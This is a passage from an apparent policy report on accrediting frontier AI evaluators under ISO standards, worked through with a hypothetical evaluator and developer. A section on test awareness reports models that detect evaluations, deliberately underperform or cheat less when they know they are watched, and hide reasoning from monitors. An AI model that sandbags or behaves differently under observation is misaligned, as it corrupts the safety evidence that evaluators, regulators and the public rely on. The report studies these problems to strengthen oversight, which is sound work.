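The model's score hasn't changed, but the upper limit is now above 50%, so Fenwick can't report with 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold. The chance that the true rate exceeds 50% rises from about 2% with sampling uncertainty alone to about 11% with all three sources, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior information.

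Writing more tasks would not be enough. With 1,000 tasks, the sampling part falls to 1.5 points and the upper limit to 50.7%. Even with unlimited tasks, the limit would be 50.4%, because the other two sources of uncertainty would remain. Fenwick would do better to work on the prompts and tools. If it could cut their component from 6 points to just under 3, the original 100 tasks would be enough.

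These figures are somewhat optimistic. Tasks often come in families that draw on the same knowledge, so a model that solves one tends to solve the rest. If the 100 tasks were 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the sampling part would grow from 4.9 to 7.3 points and the upper limit would be about 56%. The three sources may also be linked, for instance if some prompts produce longer answers and the grader makes more mistakes on those.

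A more basic objection is that the calculation treats the choice of prompts as noise that could push the score either way. This makes sense if the measurand is average performance, but an attacker will look for the best prompt and use it. Suppose Fenwick's combinations scored between 31% and 49%. If the measurand is what an attacker could achieve, the 49% is more relevant, and sampling uncertainty alone takes its upper limit to 57%. Fenwick should pick the best combination on one set of tasks and score it on another, since the highest of several scores is partly luck.

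Developers also affect the size of these uncertainties. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how fast an evaluator may query a released model can prevent statistically significant results. Access to the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can reduce the variance. An assessor who finds a wide uncertainty in Fenwick's report should therefore check what Fenwick asked Calder for and what Calder provided.

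### When the model suspects a test

All of these calculations assume that the model performs equally well whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Suppose Calder's model can solve 48% of such tasks, but detects the test and deliberately fails one in six of those it could solve. Its score will be about 40%. If Fenwick increases the number of tasks to 10,000, the score will still be about 40%, with an upper limit from sampling of 40.8%, so Fenwick will be more confident in the wrong number. Random errors tend to cancel out over many tasks, but this error is a bias because it always lowers the score.

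Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96% figure comes from a single test of one model, and it does not measure how often the model acted differently as a result or how much that would raise or lower a capability score. But AISI itself calls this awareness an important limitation that may undermine the reliability of its results.

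To correct for a bias, a laboratory has to know its direction and rough size. The evidence on both is thin. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one of the few measurements, from a quick experiment on tasks that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. When an added sentence told Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than capability, but an effect of 27 points would far outweigh everything in Fenwick's calculation.

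Anthropic's own audits have a similar gap. A judging model with access to readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal workings found that, in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. In capability tests, even the direction is uncertain, because a model might hold back to look harmless or work harder to get a good score.

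Fenwick could run each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the scores. With deeper access, it could train the model further on similar tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. It could also read the model's written reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues say can help to tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a true limit, but this method is getting weaker. AISI found that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude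 that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Clause 7.6 accepts an estimate of uncertainty based on theory or practical experience when a rigorous one is impossible. Fenwick has little theory or experience from which to estimate the effect of test awareness. It could report that the 40% holds only if the model performed at full capability, and describe what it did to check. An assessor could reasonably record a nonconformity if the report gave "40% ± 8" without mentioning this condition.

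### Pass, fail or neither

A decision rule states how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it compares a result with a limit. Clause 7.1.3 requires the laboratory to define the rule and, unless the specification already contains one, to agree on it with the customer. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) call for this to happen before anyone takes a measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

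The usual device is a guard band, a safety margin between the limit and the highest result that passes. Laboratories normally base it on the expanded uncertainty, which is about twice the standard uncertainty, so 16 points for Fenwick. Applied to Calder's model, some of the rules that ILAC describes work out as follows:

| Rule | Guard band | Highest score that passes | Verdict on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
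| Simple acceptance | None | Just under 50% | Pass |
| Risk of a false pass under 5% | 13 points | About 37% | Fail |
| Risk of a false pass under 2.5% | 16 points | 34% | Fail |
| Same margin, four possible verdicts | 16 points | 34% | Conditional pass |

Under simple acceptance, a model that scores just below the threshold has almost a 50% chance of actually being above it. The last rule seems the most informative here because a "conditional pass" means that the score was below the threshold but its uncertainty range extended above it, whereas a plain "fail" could suggest that Fenwick had shown the model to be dangerous.

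Other fields set the margin according to which mistake is worse. Anti-doping laboratories report an athlete only if the result exceeds the limit by a margin, because a false accusation is so damaging. In one example that ILAC cites, traffic police want 99.9% certainty that a driver was over the speed limit. For a hazardous model, the worse mistake is a false pass, so the margin belongs on the other side of the threshold.

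ILAC reasons that customers may choose the decision rule because they bear the risk of a wrong verdict. That makes sense when a factory sends its gauges for calibration, but when Calder orders a test of its own model, Calder chooses the rule and the public bears much of the risk. Legislation can require laboratories to use a particular decision rule, so a law that sets a capability threshold should probably set the rule as well. It could copy the anti-doping system, which fixes one margin for all laboratories, whatever their own uncertainty. If the margin instead depends on each evaluator's own estimate of uncertainty, an evaluator can produce more passes by leaving sources of uncertainty out of its calculation.

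If Fenwick had grown too close to its client, it could drop the 6 points for prompts and tools and announce a pass at 95% confidence without changing any scores. An inspector could catch this fairly easily by comparing the calculation with the one in last year's reports. It would be harder to challenge Fenwick if it reduced the 6 points to 2 by trying only similar prompts.

Evaluators could meet the requirements on decision rules and reporting sooner than the other technical requirements. Under clause 7.8.6, Fenwick's report would have to identify which results a verdict covers, which requirement the model met or missed, and which decision rule Fenwick applied. The standard also separates results, such as "the model solved 40% of these tasks", from opinions and interpretations, such as "the model gives no meaningful help to a weapon-maker", which only authorised staff may issue. Kalkar and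 colleagues would also have evaluators list what they excluded from the review, and reject findings about a developer or a whole family of models. When Calder updates the model, Fenwick's finding needs a fresh review.

Most of what's missing is on the client's side of the contract. Developers' safety policies often describe thresholds in words, and someone has to turn each description into a number that a laboratory can test. UK AISI has made it a long-term goal to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold. Someone also has to decide what happens after an inconclusive result, and the BSI document expressly gives no rule for that. A water laboratory takes another sample, but Calder may have a launch planned too soon for a retest.

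### Comparing laboratories

Clause 7.7 requires a laboratory to keep monitoring the validity of its results. Fenwick could repeat a share of its runs, have people re-mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdict, and test its frozen model at intervals. It must plan how often to run these checks and act when one fails. Expert probing of a model fits this requirement less well. According to UK AISI, evaluators usually try each scenario only once, so nobody knows whether a second attempt would have ended the same way.

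A laboratory could pass all these checks and still be consistently wrong, so the standard also requires comparison with other laboratories where this is available and appropriate. The most formal kind is proficiency testing, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for its providers. The provider checks that the samples are alike and will stay stable, then sends one to each laboratory to test independently. It then compares the results with an assigned value, which may come from a reference laboratory or from the participants' consensus.

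A common score divides the difference between a laboratory's result and the assigned value by a standard deviation that the provider has set. Suppose ten evaluators test one frozen model, with an assigned value of 44% and a standard deviation of 4 points. Fenwick's result of 40% gets a score of −1, which is acceptable. A result of 57% would score 3.25 and a result of 31% would score −3.25. Scores above 3 or below −3 normally call for an investigation. If the laboratory that reported 31% had scored well two years earlier, the change would be worth an inspector's time.

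No such scheme is known to exist for frontier AI evaluators. The closest thing is a series of joint exercises by government AI institutes. In the first, a 2024 pilot, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. They documented their methods and ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The published findings concern method and procedure rather than the model. The main lesson was that even small differences in method could change the results. This effect accounts for the 6 points in Fenwick's calculation.

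The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes gave two open-weight models translated prompts in ten languages, and both a grading model and people marked the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the grading model both varied between languages. An evaluator that has validated its grader in English therefore can't assume that the grader works in Telugu.

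In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants again concentrated much more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored.

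These exercises were useful research, but they could not show whether any one institute was competent. In the pilot, the participants debugged the code and analysed the results together. In a proficiency test that would be collusion, because the provider wants to find out what each laboratory does on its own. The exercises also involved government bodies, while the evaluators that developers hire are mostly private.

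A real scheme could start with open-weight models, which stay the same for every participant. It should probably have two rounds. In the first, every laboratory would use the same tasks and prompts, which would expose mistakes in software and grading. In the second, each laboratory would get only the question, such as "what share of these tasks could a determined attacker complete with this model?", and choose its own prompts and tools. The second round would be more revealing but much harder to score. If all but one laboratory missed a technique that improves the model's performance, the consensus estimate would be too low, and the laboratory that found the technique would look like the outlier.

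### Changing methods without a new accreditation

A fixed scope of accreditation lists particular methods, sometimes specifying the edition. A laboratory that wants to issue accredited results with a new method has to apply to extend its scope and wait for approval. This process would be a poor fit for an evaluator that rewrites its tasks every few months.

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, allows a flexible scope, which describes an area of competence within which the laboratory may change its methods. Before granting a flexible scope, the accreditation body examines how the laboratory develops, validates and approves methods, because the body will rely on that process afterwards. The laboratory keeps an up-to-date list of the tests it offers, and assessors check a selection of the changes on later visits.

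Fenwick's flexible scope might read "automatically scored tests of language models on computer-security tasks, by documented in-house methods". Fenwick could then add tasks, give the model new tools, or test a model on the day it is released. It could not run studies with human volunteers, because recruiting people and designing a controlled trial take different skills, and nobody has checked whether Fenwick has them.

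This would remove most of the waiting for the accreditation body, but Fenwick would still have to validate its methods. Clause 7.2 requires a laboratory to determine the effect of any change to a validated method and to validate again if the change matters. UK AISI expected even its lightest round of tests to take one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and evaluators have sometimes had less than a week with a new model. Fenwick would therefore have to validate its methods beforehand, on older models. But the new model may behave in a way that no older model did. For example, a method that relied on reading the model's reasoning might have failed without warning on GPT-6 Astra if it had been validated on models that could do 6 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out their reasoning.

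So a flexible scope could probably keep pace with new tasks and tools, which make up most of the changes an evaluator makes in a normal month. It would work less well when a new model undermines an assumption behind the method. The accreditation body could require Fenwick to list those assumptions, recheck them for each major model, and suspend the method if any of them no longer holds.

Flexibility also requires more trust in the evaluator between visits. If Fenwick wanted to please Calder, it could replace some of its tasks with harder ones, so that Calder's model solved fewer and looked safer. Fenwick might have a respectable technical reason for each change. An inspector could check the effect by rerunning the old and new tasks on Fenwick's frozen model. If that model scored 31% on the old tasks and 22% on the new ones, the tasks got harder, and Fenwick should have adjusted the threshold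 or explained why not.

### Is the science ready for ISO/IEC 17025?

Cotra's objection that the methods are still too unsettled also applies here. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. AISI, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), puts best practice first and says it could later inform formal technical standards. If AISI has the order right, an accreditation body that started now would assess evaluators against practices that may look misguided in two years.

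Accreditation could also do some harm. Few readers of an accredited report would know that the accreditation covered the counting of solved tasks and not the claim that the model is safe. Small evaluators would spend scarce staff time on documentation. Accreditation bodies need technical assessors who understand the work, and most people with that knowledge now work for developers or for the evaluators they would be assessing.

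However, ISO/IEC 17025 does not require a mature science or an agreed method. Laboratories in many fields hold accreditation for methods they developed themselves. They have to validate the method for a stated use, estimate the uncertainty, keep records and claim no more than the results support. AI evaluators could do several of these things better now, without a scientific breakthrough. In the worked example, Fenwick could not have announced a pass under the standard with an uncertainty estimate that covered only sampling error.

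The second side has the better argument about narrow capability tests with clear answers, such as finding a flag on a computer. Repeated runs, several sets of prompts and a frozen reference model would already give an assessor solid evidence to examine. The sceptics are right about tests of how a model tends to behave. A model's awareness that it is being tested could have an effect larger than the quantity measured, and nobody can yet estimate that effect. Biology question sets fall in between, because the grading can be sound while the link to real harm remains a matter of expert opinion.

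An accreditation body could accept only part of this at first. ILAC notes that some tests need no verdict, and that the laboratory can then report just the result with its uncertainty. Fenwick's first scope could cover success rates on computer-security tasks and exclude any statement that a model is below a danger threshold. Calder would get a less quotable report, and might switch to an unaccredited, less scrupulous evaluator unless the law or its customers required an accredited one.

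## ISO/IEC 42006 and the difference between certifying a management system and testing a model

Calder can buy an accredited certificate for how it manages AI, but not yet an accredited test of its model for dangerous capabilities. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. A certificate states that Calder runs such a system and that it meets the standard, but does not cover how any particular model behaves.

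Under the standard, Calder assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs, and records them in a "statement of applicability". Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* points out that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two developers that test their models quite differently before release could therefore both hold the certificate.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Certifiers of every kind of management system work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, presents that standard alongside the additions for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. Under the general standard, auditors first study the client's documents. They then check how the client works in practice by interviewing staff, watching them work and reading a sample of records. Someone who took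 no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with shorter audits during that period.

The most detailed additions in *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) concern auditor competence. Each auditor needs at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, 24 hours of training, and recent auditing experience. The team must know about machine learning and the client's field of AI, such as image recognition. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three audits of information-security management appear to be enough until the end of 2027. These minimums seem modest for auditing a frontier developer, since someone could meet them all without ever having tested a model.

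To protect impartiality, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certifiers from offering management-system consultancy, much as ISO/IEC 17065 bans consultancy on products. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that the ban covers advising ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments.

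An annex to ISO/IEC 42006 sets out how to calculate the length of an audit. The certifier may divide the time among its auditors but may not reduce the total. An accreditation body can later compare the days a certifier recorded with the days the annex required. A certifier that had grown too close to Calder would therefore find it hard to shorten its audits unnoticed, although its auditors could still spend the full time asking easy questions.

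Before an audit, the certifier must ask which records, such as source code or raw data, the client will withhold as confidential. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. This rule formally gives certifiers a stronger position than most AI evaluators have, although a certifier that refuses to proceed may lose the fee.

ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids outsourcing, so Calder's certifier could not hand part of the audit to Fenwick, but it could take on an individual from Fenwick as a technical expert, provided an auditor was always present.

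### Who issues the certificates and who holds them

According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, ANAB opened its accreditation programme in January 2024. ISO/IEC 42006 came out eighteen months later. One of ANAB's accredited certifiers, Schellman, had certified Anthropic by January 2025. DEKRA (2025) announced its ANAB accreditation in November 2025, and DQS (2026) announced its own in February 2026.

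In Britain, UKAS began with a pilot of seven certifiers in a first group and 12 in a second, and observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first to gain the UKAS accreditation and that it also held one from RvA, the Dutch accreditation body. BSI (2026) says it added ANAB's in March 2026. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation the same month, and LRQA has also announced one from UKAS.

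IAF (2025) reported that the Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body, accredited its first certifier against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then began moving that certifier to the published version. In July, O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that the accounting firm Aprio had gained accreditation.

Several of the largest American developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. xAI (2026) says in its safety framework that it considers the standard in annual reviews, but does not claim there to hold a certificate.

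The certificates vary considerably in scope. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company's management system covers its consumer and business products and its models. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app, but Google Cloud's description does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. IBM obtained certification for its Granite models, with Schellman as auditor. Microsoft has a certificate from Mastermind for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Microsoft calls Mastermind "ISO-accredited", but ISO does not accredit anyone.

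Three of these certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006. AWS announced its certificate, which covers four services, in November 2024 and had no findings in its first surveillance audit a year later. Google Cloud's followed in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The original auditors therefore did not have to meet the new standard's minimum requirements for competence. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, so later audits by ANAB-accredited certifiers should meet the standard.

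### A certified developer misses a dangerous capability

Suppose Calder gets its certificate in March. In October it releases a new model that can help a novice troubleshoot a failed virology experiment over a long conversation. Calder missed this because its own biology test consisted only of single questions.

In March, the certifier's auditors read Calder's risk assessment, which listed biological misuse, and the procedure that requires a biology test and a named manager's signature before each release. They interviewed the manager and sat in on a release meeting. They picked three of Calder's last eight releases and found a test record and a signature for each. Their report included the required disclaimer that an audit is based on a sample of the available information.

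The auditors could not have examined the October model, because it did not exist yet. They also did not question the older models or rerun any of Calder's tests, and ISO/IEC 42006 did not require them to. A good auditor might have asked how Calder knew that single questions were enough, and recorded a nonconformity if nobody could answer. But to see for themselves that the test was too weak, the auditors would have needed to know how people get dangerous help out of a model.

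In November an outside researcher discovers the capability. Calder's contract with the certifier must require Calder to report promptly anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, the departure of key staff and major changes to processes. Calder could argue that a discovery about one model is not on that list. But if the researcher complains to the certifier, the certifier must consider whether Calder's management system is effective, and it may audit at short notice. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit team must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system responsible.

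The auditors would find that Calder had followed its procedure, run the test and recorded a pass. Since the discovery, Calder has restricted the model, analysed the cause and rewritten the test. The auditors might record a nonconformity about how Calder validates its tests, which Calder would then correct. The certifier has to suspend a certificate if the management system has "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the requirements. One missed capability might not count as such a failure, so the certificate could remain valid without anyone having broken a rule.

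The outcome would probably be different if Calder had skipped the biology test to meet a launch date and backdated the record. Auditors could prove this by comparing the record with the computing logs, and suspension would be hard to avoid. A management-system audit therefore offers some protection against a developer that ignores its own procedures, but much less against one that carefully follows a bad procedure.

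The certifier's insurance would not necessarily help people harmed by the model either. ISO/IEC 42006 requires cover in proportion to the client's turnover, but a note explains that the liability in question is for damage from breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

The two jobs need different people:

| | Management-system auditor | Model tester |
|---|---|---|
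| Background | IT or data protection, some AI work, auditing | Machine learning, plus a field such as virology or hacking |
| Main skill | Tracing a failure to the procedure or person responsible | Getting the model to perform as well as it can |
| Evidence | Interviews, observation, a sample of records | Answers and actions of the model, sometimes its reasoning |
| Use of statistics | Choosing which records to sample | Estimating uncertainty and comparing a result with a threshold |
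| Likely to notice | A skipped test | A test that is too weak |

Since August 2026, PECB has had UKAS accreditation to certify individual lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 (PECB, 2026). No comparable accredited credential is known for people who test frontier models.

### What the certificate is worth

Supporters of management-system certification can fairly point out that it already exists, while accredited testing of frontier models does not. It also scales well. One audit programme covers all the models a developer builds within the certified scope, whereas each new model needs a new test. Certifiers can retrain people who already audit information security, and can serve hundreds of clients under one accreditation.

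Another argument for auditing the management system is that much of the risk from AI lies in how organisations behave. A tester who gets a finished model for a few days won't learn whether anyone at Calder has the authority to stop a launch, or whether staff who raise concerns get an answer. The tester may not know whether Calder later released the same version. An auditor can look into all of this, and that information is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy from Calder.

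The way companies advertise the certificate encourages people to mistake it for evidence about a model. BSI claims in a press release, carried in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), that certification demonstrates that clients' AI systems are "developed and managed responsibly, transparently and ethically". Anthropic's announcement lists rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its certified framework. Someone reading these statements quickly could easily conclude that an outsider had checked how the systems behave.

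ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. EY CertifyPoint's *Cloud QMS Master Certificate* (2026), which covers Google's quality management rather than its AI management, disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

A well-managed developer is plausibly more likely to find dangerous capabilities before release, so a management system certificate may be weak evidence that the developer's model is safe. Measuring the strength of that evidence would require comparing the hazards missed by certified and uncertified developers, but there are too few frontier developers for a convincing comparison. Six of the largest American AI companies already hold certificates, so a buyer can't use certification to tell which of the six has the safer model.

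### What the certifier's rules leave out

ISO/IEC 42006 may be incomplete even on independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) sets out a protocol for grading how independent an audit of an AI agent is. It grades three things from 0 to 3: who controls and pays the auditor, how far the auditor relies on the same AI components as the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that ISO/IEC 42006 covers control and payment but not shared components or the integrity of evidence.

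Suppose Calder's model drafts the company's test reports, and the certifier uses the same model to read them. The model may overlook in the reading what it overlooked in the writing. If writer and reader each miss a fault with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (*p* = 10%), two independent reviewers would both miss 1%. Two perfectly correlated reviewers would both miss 10%, so the second would add nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander take a ρ of about 0.44 from a panel of nine AI judges, drawn from seven model families, whose votes were worth only about two independent ones. At that correlation, both reviewers would miss about 5% of faults. The judges were rating text rather than auditing anyone, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison indicative, not established.

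An outside certifier paid by Calder gets a 2 for control and payment on their scale. If it used Calder's model to read the reports, it would get a 0 for shared components, and so a 0 overall. A certifier whose staff read the reports themselves would largely avoid this problem.

The gap on evidence matters even if the certifier uses no AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to verify information before they treat it as evidence. But neither standard requires records that would reveal later changes, so Calder could rewrite a test log before the auditors arrived. The protocol gives ordinary logs like this a 1. For a 2, the records need digital signatures and an outside witness to their contents, so that anyone can detect a later change. Such records would also help an accreditation body find out, a year later, what a certifier had seen.

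Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to state whether the observation was complete, which population it came from and what it excluded. That would be much more informative than the general disclaimer about sampling in Calder's audit report. However, their grades measure independence rather than quality, and they concede that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". The protocol does include a step that tests how the AI system responds to harmful requests and other attacks, which ISO/IEC 42006 does not require.

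### Certifying the model as a product

Calder could get a certificate for the model itself through product certification under ISO/IEC 17065. ISO (2025) says certifiers can build audits under ISO/IEC 42006 into such schemes. A regulator or industry body would first have to write the scheme, including the tasks, the threshold, the decision rule and what happens when the model changes. A laboratory would then test a named version of Calder's model and face the measurement problems that ISO/IEC 17025 brings out. The certifier would review the results and decide whether to grant the certificate. It could use Calder's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the requirements on the organisation instead of auditing everything again.

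In the virology case, a scheme that required long conversations with the model might have caught the capability. A scheme that copied Calder's single questions would have missed it too, and would have put a mark of conformity on the model. Any scheme would also have to define which model updates need a new test, and Calder would have an incentive to call its updates minor.

No product certification scheme is known to cover the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 42007, which will guide people writing certification schemes for AI systems. DAkkS, which is leading part of the work, says the draft is moving to the Committee Draft stage, which opens it to broad international comment, and expects publication in late 2027. The guidance will supplement ISO/IEC 17067, the existing guidance on product certification schemes. Since ISO/IEC 42007 is a high-level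 framework, whoever writes a scheme for frontier models will probably still have to choose the tests and thresholds.

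## How accreditation is kept, suspended and withdrawn

Calder supplied 15% of Fenwick's income when Fenwick first gained accreditation, and it now supplies 60%. Whether the accreditation body notices the change depends on how often its assessors return and what they look at. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, sets the minimum for both.

### The accreditation cycle

Fenwick applies for accreditation for a particular scope of work. During the first assessment, the assessors watch its staff do some of that work, which accreditation bodies call witnessing. The assessors record any nonconformities, and Fenwick corrects them. Someone who took no part in the assessment then decides whether to grant the accreditation.

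The decision starts a cycle of at most five years. The accreditation body must assess a sample of the scope at least every two years, normally on site, and carry out a reassessment before the cycle ends. Some accreditation bodies are stricter. ANAB's *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022), which applies to certifiers of management systems, requires office assessments and witnessed audits at least once a year. IAS (2021), another American accreditation body, gives such certifiers a four-year cycle. In Germany, DAkkS's *Surveillance phase* says that the body may shorten the intervals or carry out an extra assessment at any time if it has good reason. DAkkS's reassessment covers the entire scope and every requirement, as the first assessment did.

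A two-year gap between visits would be too long for an AI evaluator. The whole rise in Calder's share of Fenwick's income could happen in that time, and Fenwick could test several generations of Calder's models. An accreditation body could deal with this fairly cheaply by requiring Fenwick to report within a month if any client's share of its income passed, say, 25%, and then visiting early.

Witnessing would be awkward too, because Calder would have to let another outsider into its secure systems before the assessor could watch Fenwick test an unreleased model. If Calder refused, the assessor could watch Fenwick test an open-weight model instead. That would show whether Fenwick's staff are competent, but not whether they stay impartial when a client wants a good result.

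### Suspension, reduction and withdrawal

UKAS's *Sanctions* distinguishes three kinds of suspension. UKAS suspends an assessor that no longer meets the standard when there is a significant probability of invalid work. An assessor can also ask to be suspended, for example because key technical staff have left, and UKAS can suspend one that has not paid its fees. A suspension usually lasts up to three months, or up to nine in exceptional cases. An assessor whose accreditation is withdrawn has to reapply and go through a full assessment.

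A sanction can cover all or part of an accreditation's scope, so Fenwick could lose its accreditation for biology tests and keep the one for computer security. It could still sell biology tests as long as it did not present them as accredited. Its earlier reports would remain valid unless it turned out to have issued them incorrectly.

The rules on dishonesty are stricter. ISO/IEC 17011 requires the accreditation body to start withdrawal if there is evidence that an assessor committed fraud, or intentionally hid information or gave false information. ANAB first suspends the assessor for at least 30 days, according to its *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information, or Intentional Violation*. The assessor has 10 business days to refute the evidence. It can appeal afterwards, but only on whether ANAB followed its own process.

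At DAkkS, an Accreditation Committee decides on suspensions, reductions and withdrawals. Accreditation bodies normally hear appeals themselves, but assign them to people who did not make the original decision. A British dispute about an assessor's ownership shows how these stages work in practice.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certifies building products. In July 2025 it changed from a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, to a company limited by shares, so that it could take outside investment. BBA (2026) says it had discussed the plan with UKAS that March. In September, UKAS's assessors recommended transferring the accreditation to the new company, subject to an independent review, but UKAS refused the transfer in December. In February 2026 UKAS made an unannounced assessment of the corporate structure and suspended all of BBA's accreditations. UKAS rejected BBA's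 first appeal, which was against the refusal. BBA appealed again in March, against both the refusal and the suspension, and UKAS asked it to approve the members of the review panel.

Outsiders can't tell whether BBA or UKAS is right about why BBA's accreditation was suspended. NFRC's *UKAS and BBA Release Statements Updating Industry on Suspension* (2026) reports BBA as saying that UKAS has raised no concerns about its technical competence and that the suspension focuses on its restructuring. However, BBA's *Temporary suspension of UKAS accreditation* (2026) qualifies its earlier message that the suspension had nothing to do with its competency, after UKAS asked BBA to confirm that all its accredited activities were affected. UKAS's *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension* (2026) says that UKAS does not suspend anyone for minor administrative reasons, but that its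 contract with BBA prevents it from publishing the reasons for this suspension. It gives 25 November 2026 as the latest date on which the suspension could end.

The case is mildly encouraging for the supervision of AI evaluators, because UKAS suspended BBA over its structure, apparently without waiting for a bad certificate. But BBA had given UKAS advance notice, and UKAS still took almost eight months after the restructuring to suspend it. BBA's existing certificates also remain valid until they expire. If UKAS suspended Fenwick in the same way, a hospital that relied on Fenwick's reports would not learn whether the problem was a new shareholder or a client's veto over findings.

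### How often UKAS uses these powers

UKAS has granted nearly 3,000 accreditations. Poyner, its chief operating officer, reports 36,787 days of assessment in a year, or about 12 per accreditation. UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026) lists everyone who has lost, suspended or given up an accreditation. A count of the entries on 26 October 2026 gives these totals:

| Status | Accreditations |
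|---|---|
| Withdrawn by UKAS in the past 12 months | 19, held by 16 organisations |
| Suspended by UKAS and not since withdrawn | 22, held by 15 organisations |
| Suspended at the assessor's own request | 26 |
| Resigned in the past 12 months and merged into another accreditation | 37 |
| Resigned in the past 12 months for other reasons | About 125 |

UKAS withdrew 19 accreditations in a year, about 0.6% of its total. Only one belonged to a certifier. Most were for testing or inspection, and several of the firms that lost them worked with asbestos. Excluding mergers, accredited organisations gave up six or seven accreditations for each one UKAS withdrew.

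Some of these exits may have been less voluntary than they look. Shropshire Asbestos Services resigned its testing accreditation two months before UKAS withdrew its inspection accreditation. XAIS-PTS resigned two certification accreditations a month after UKAS suspended its testing accreditation. The dates do not prove that either firm was avoiding a sanction, and UKAS gives no reasons. But an AI evaluator that expected a difficult visit could resign first and so not appear in the count of withdrawals.

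There are three plausible explanations for so few sanctions. First, most accredited assessors may do good work, which would not be surprising, since many of them chose to apply. Second, problems may get fixed early. UKAS briefly suspended CSWIP, which certifies welders and welding inspectors, and restored its accreditation on 21 August 2026 after it completed the required actions, according to CSWIP's *UKAS accreditation reinstated* (2026). CSWIP is no longer on the list, which shows only current suspensions and no nonconformities. Third, UKAS may miss many problems. Nineteen withdrawals a year could be all the accreditations that deserved to be withdrawn, or only a fifth of them.

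The figures, which cover one accreditation body in one year, can't settle this. Two British failures suggest that weak detection is at least part of the answer.

### What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found

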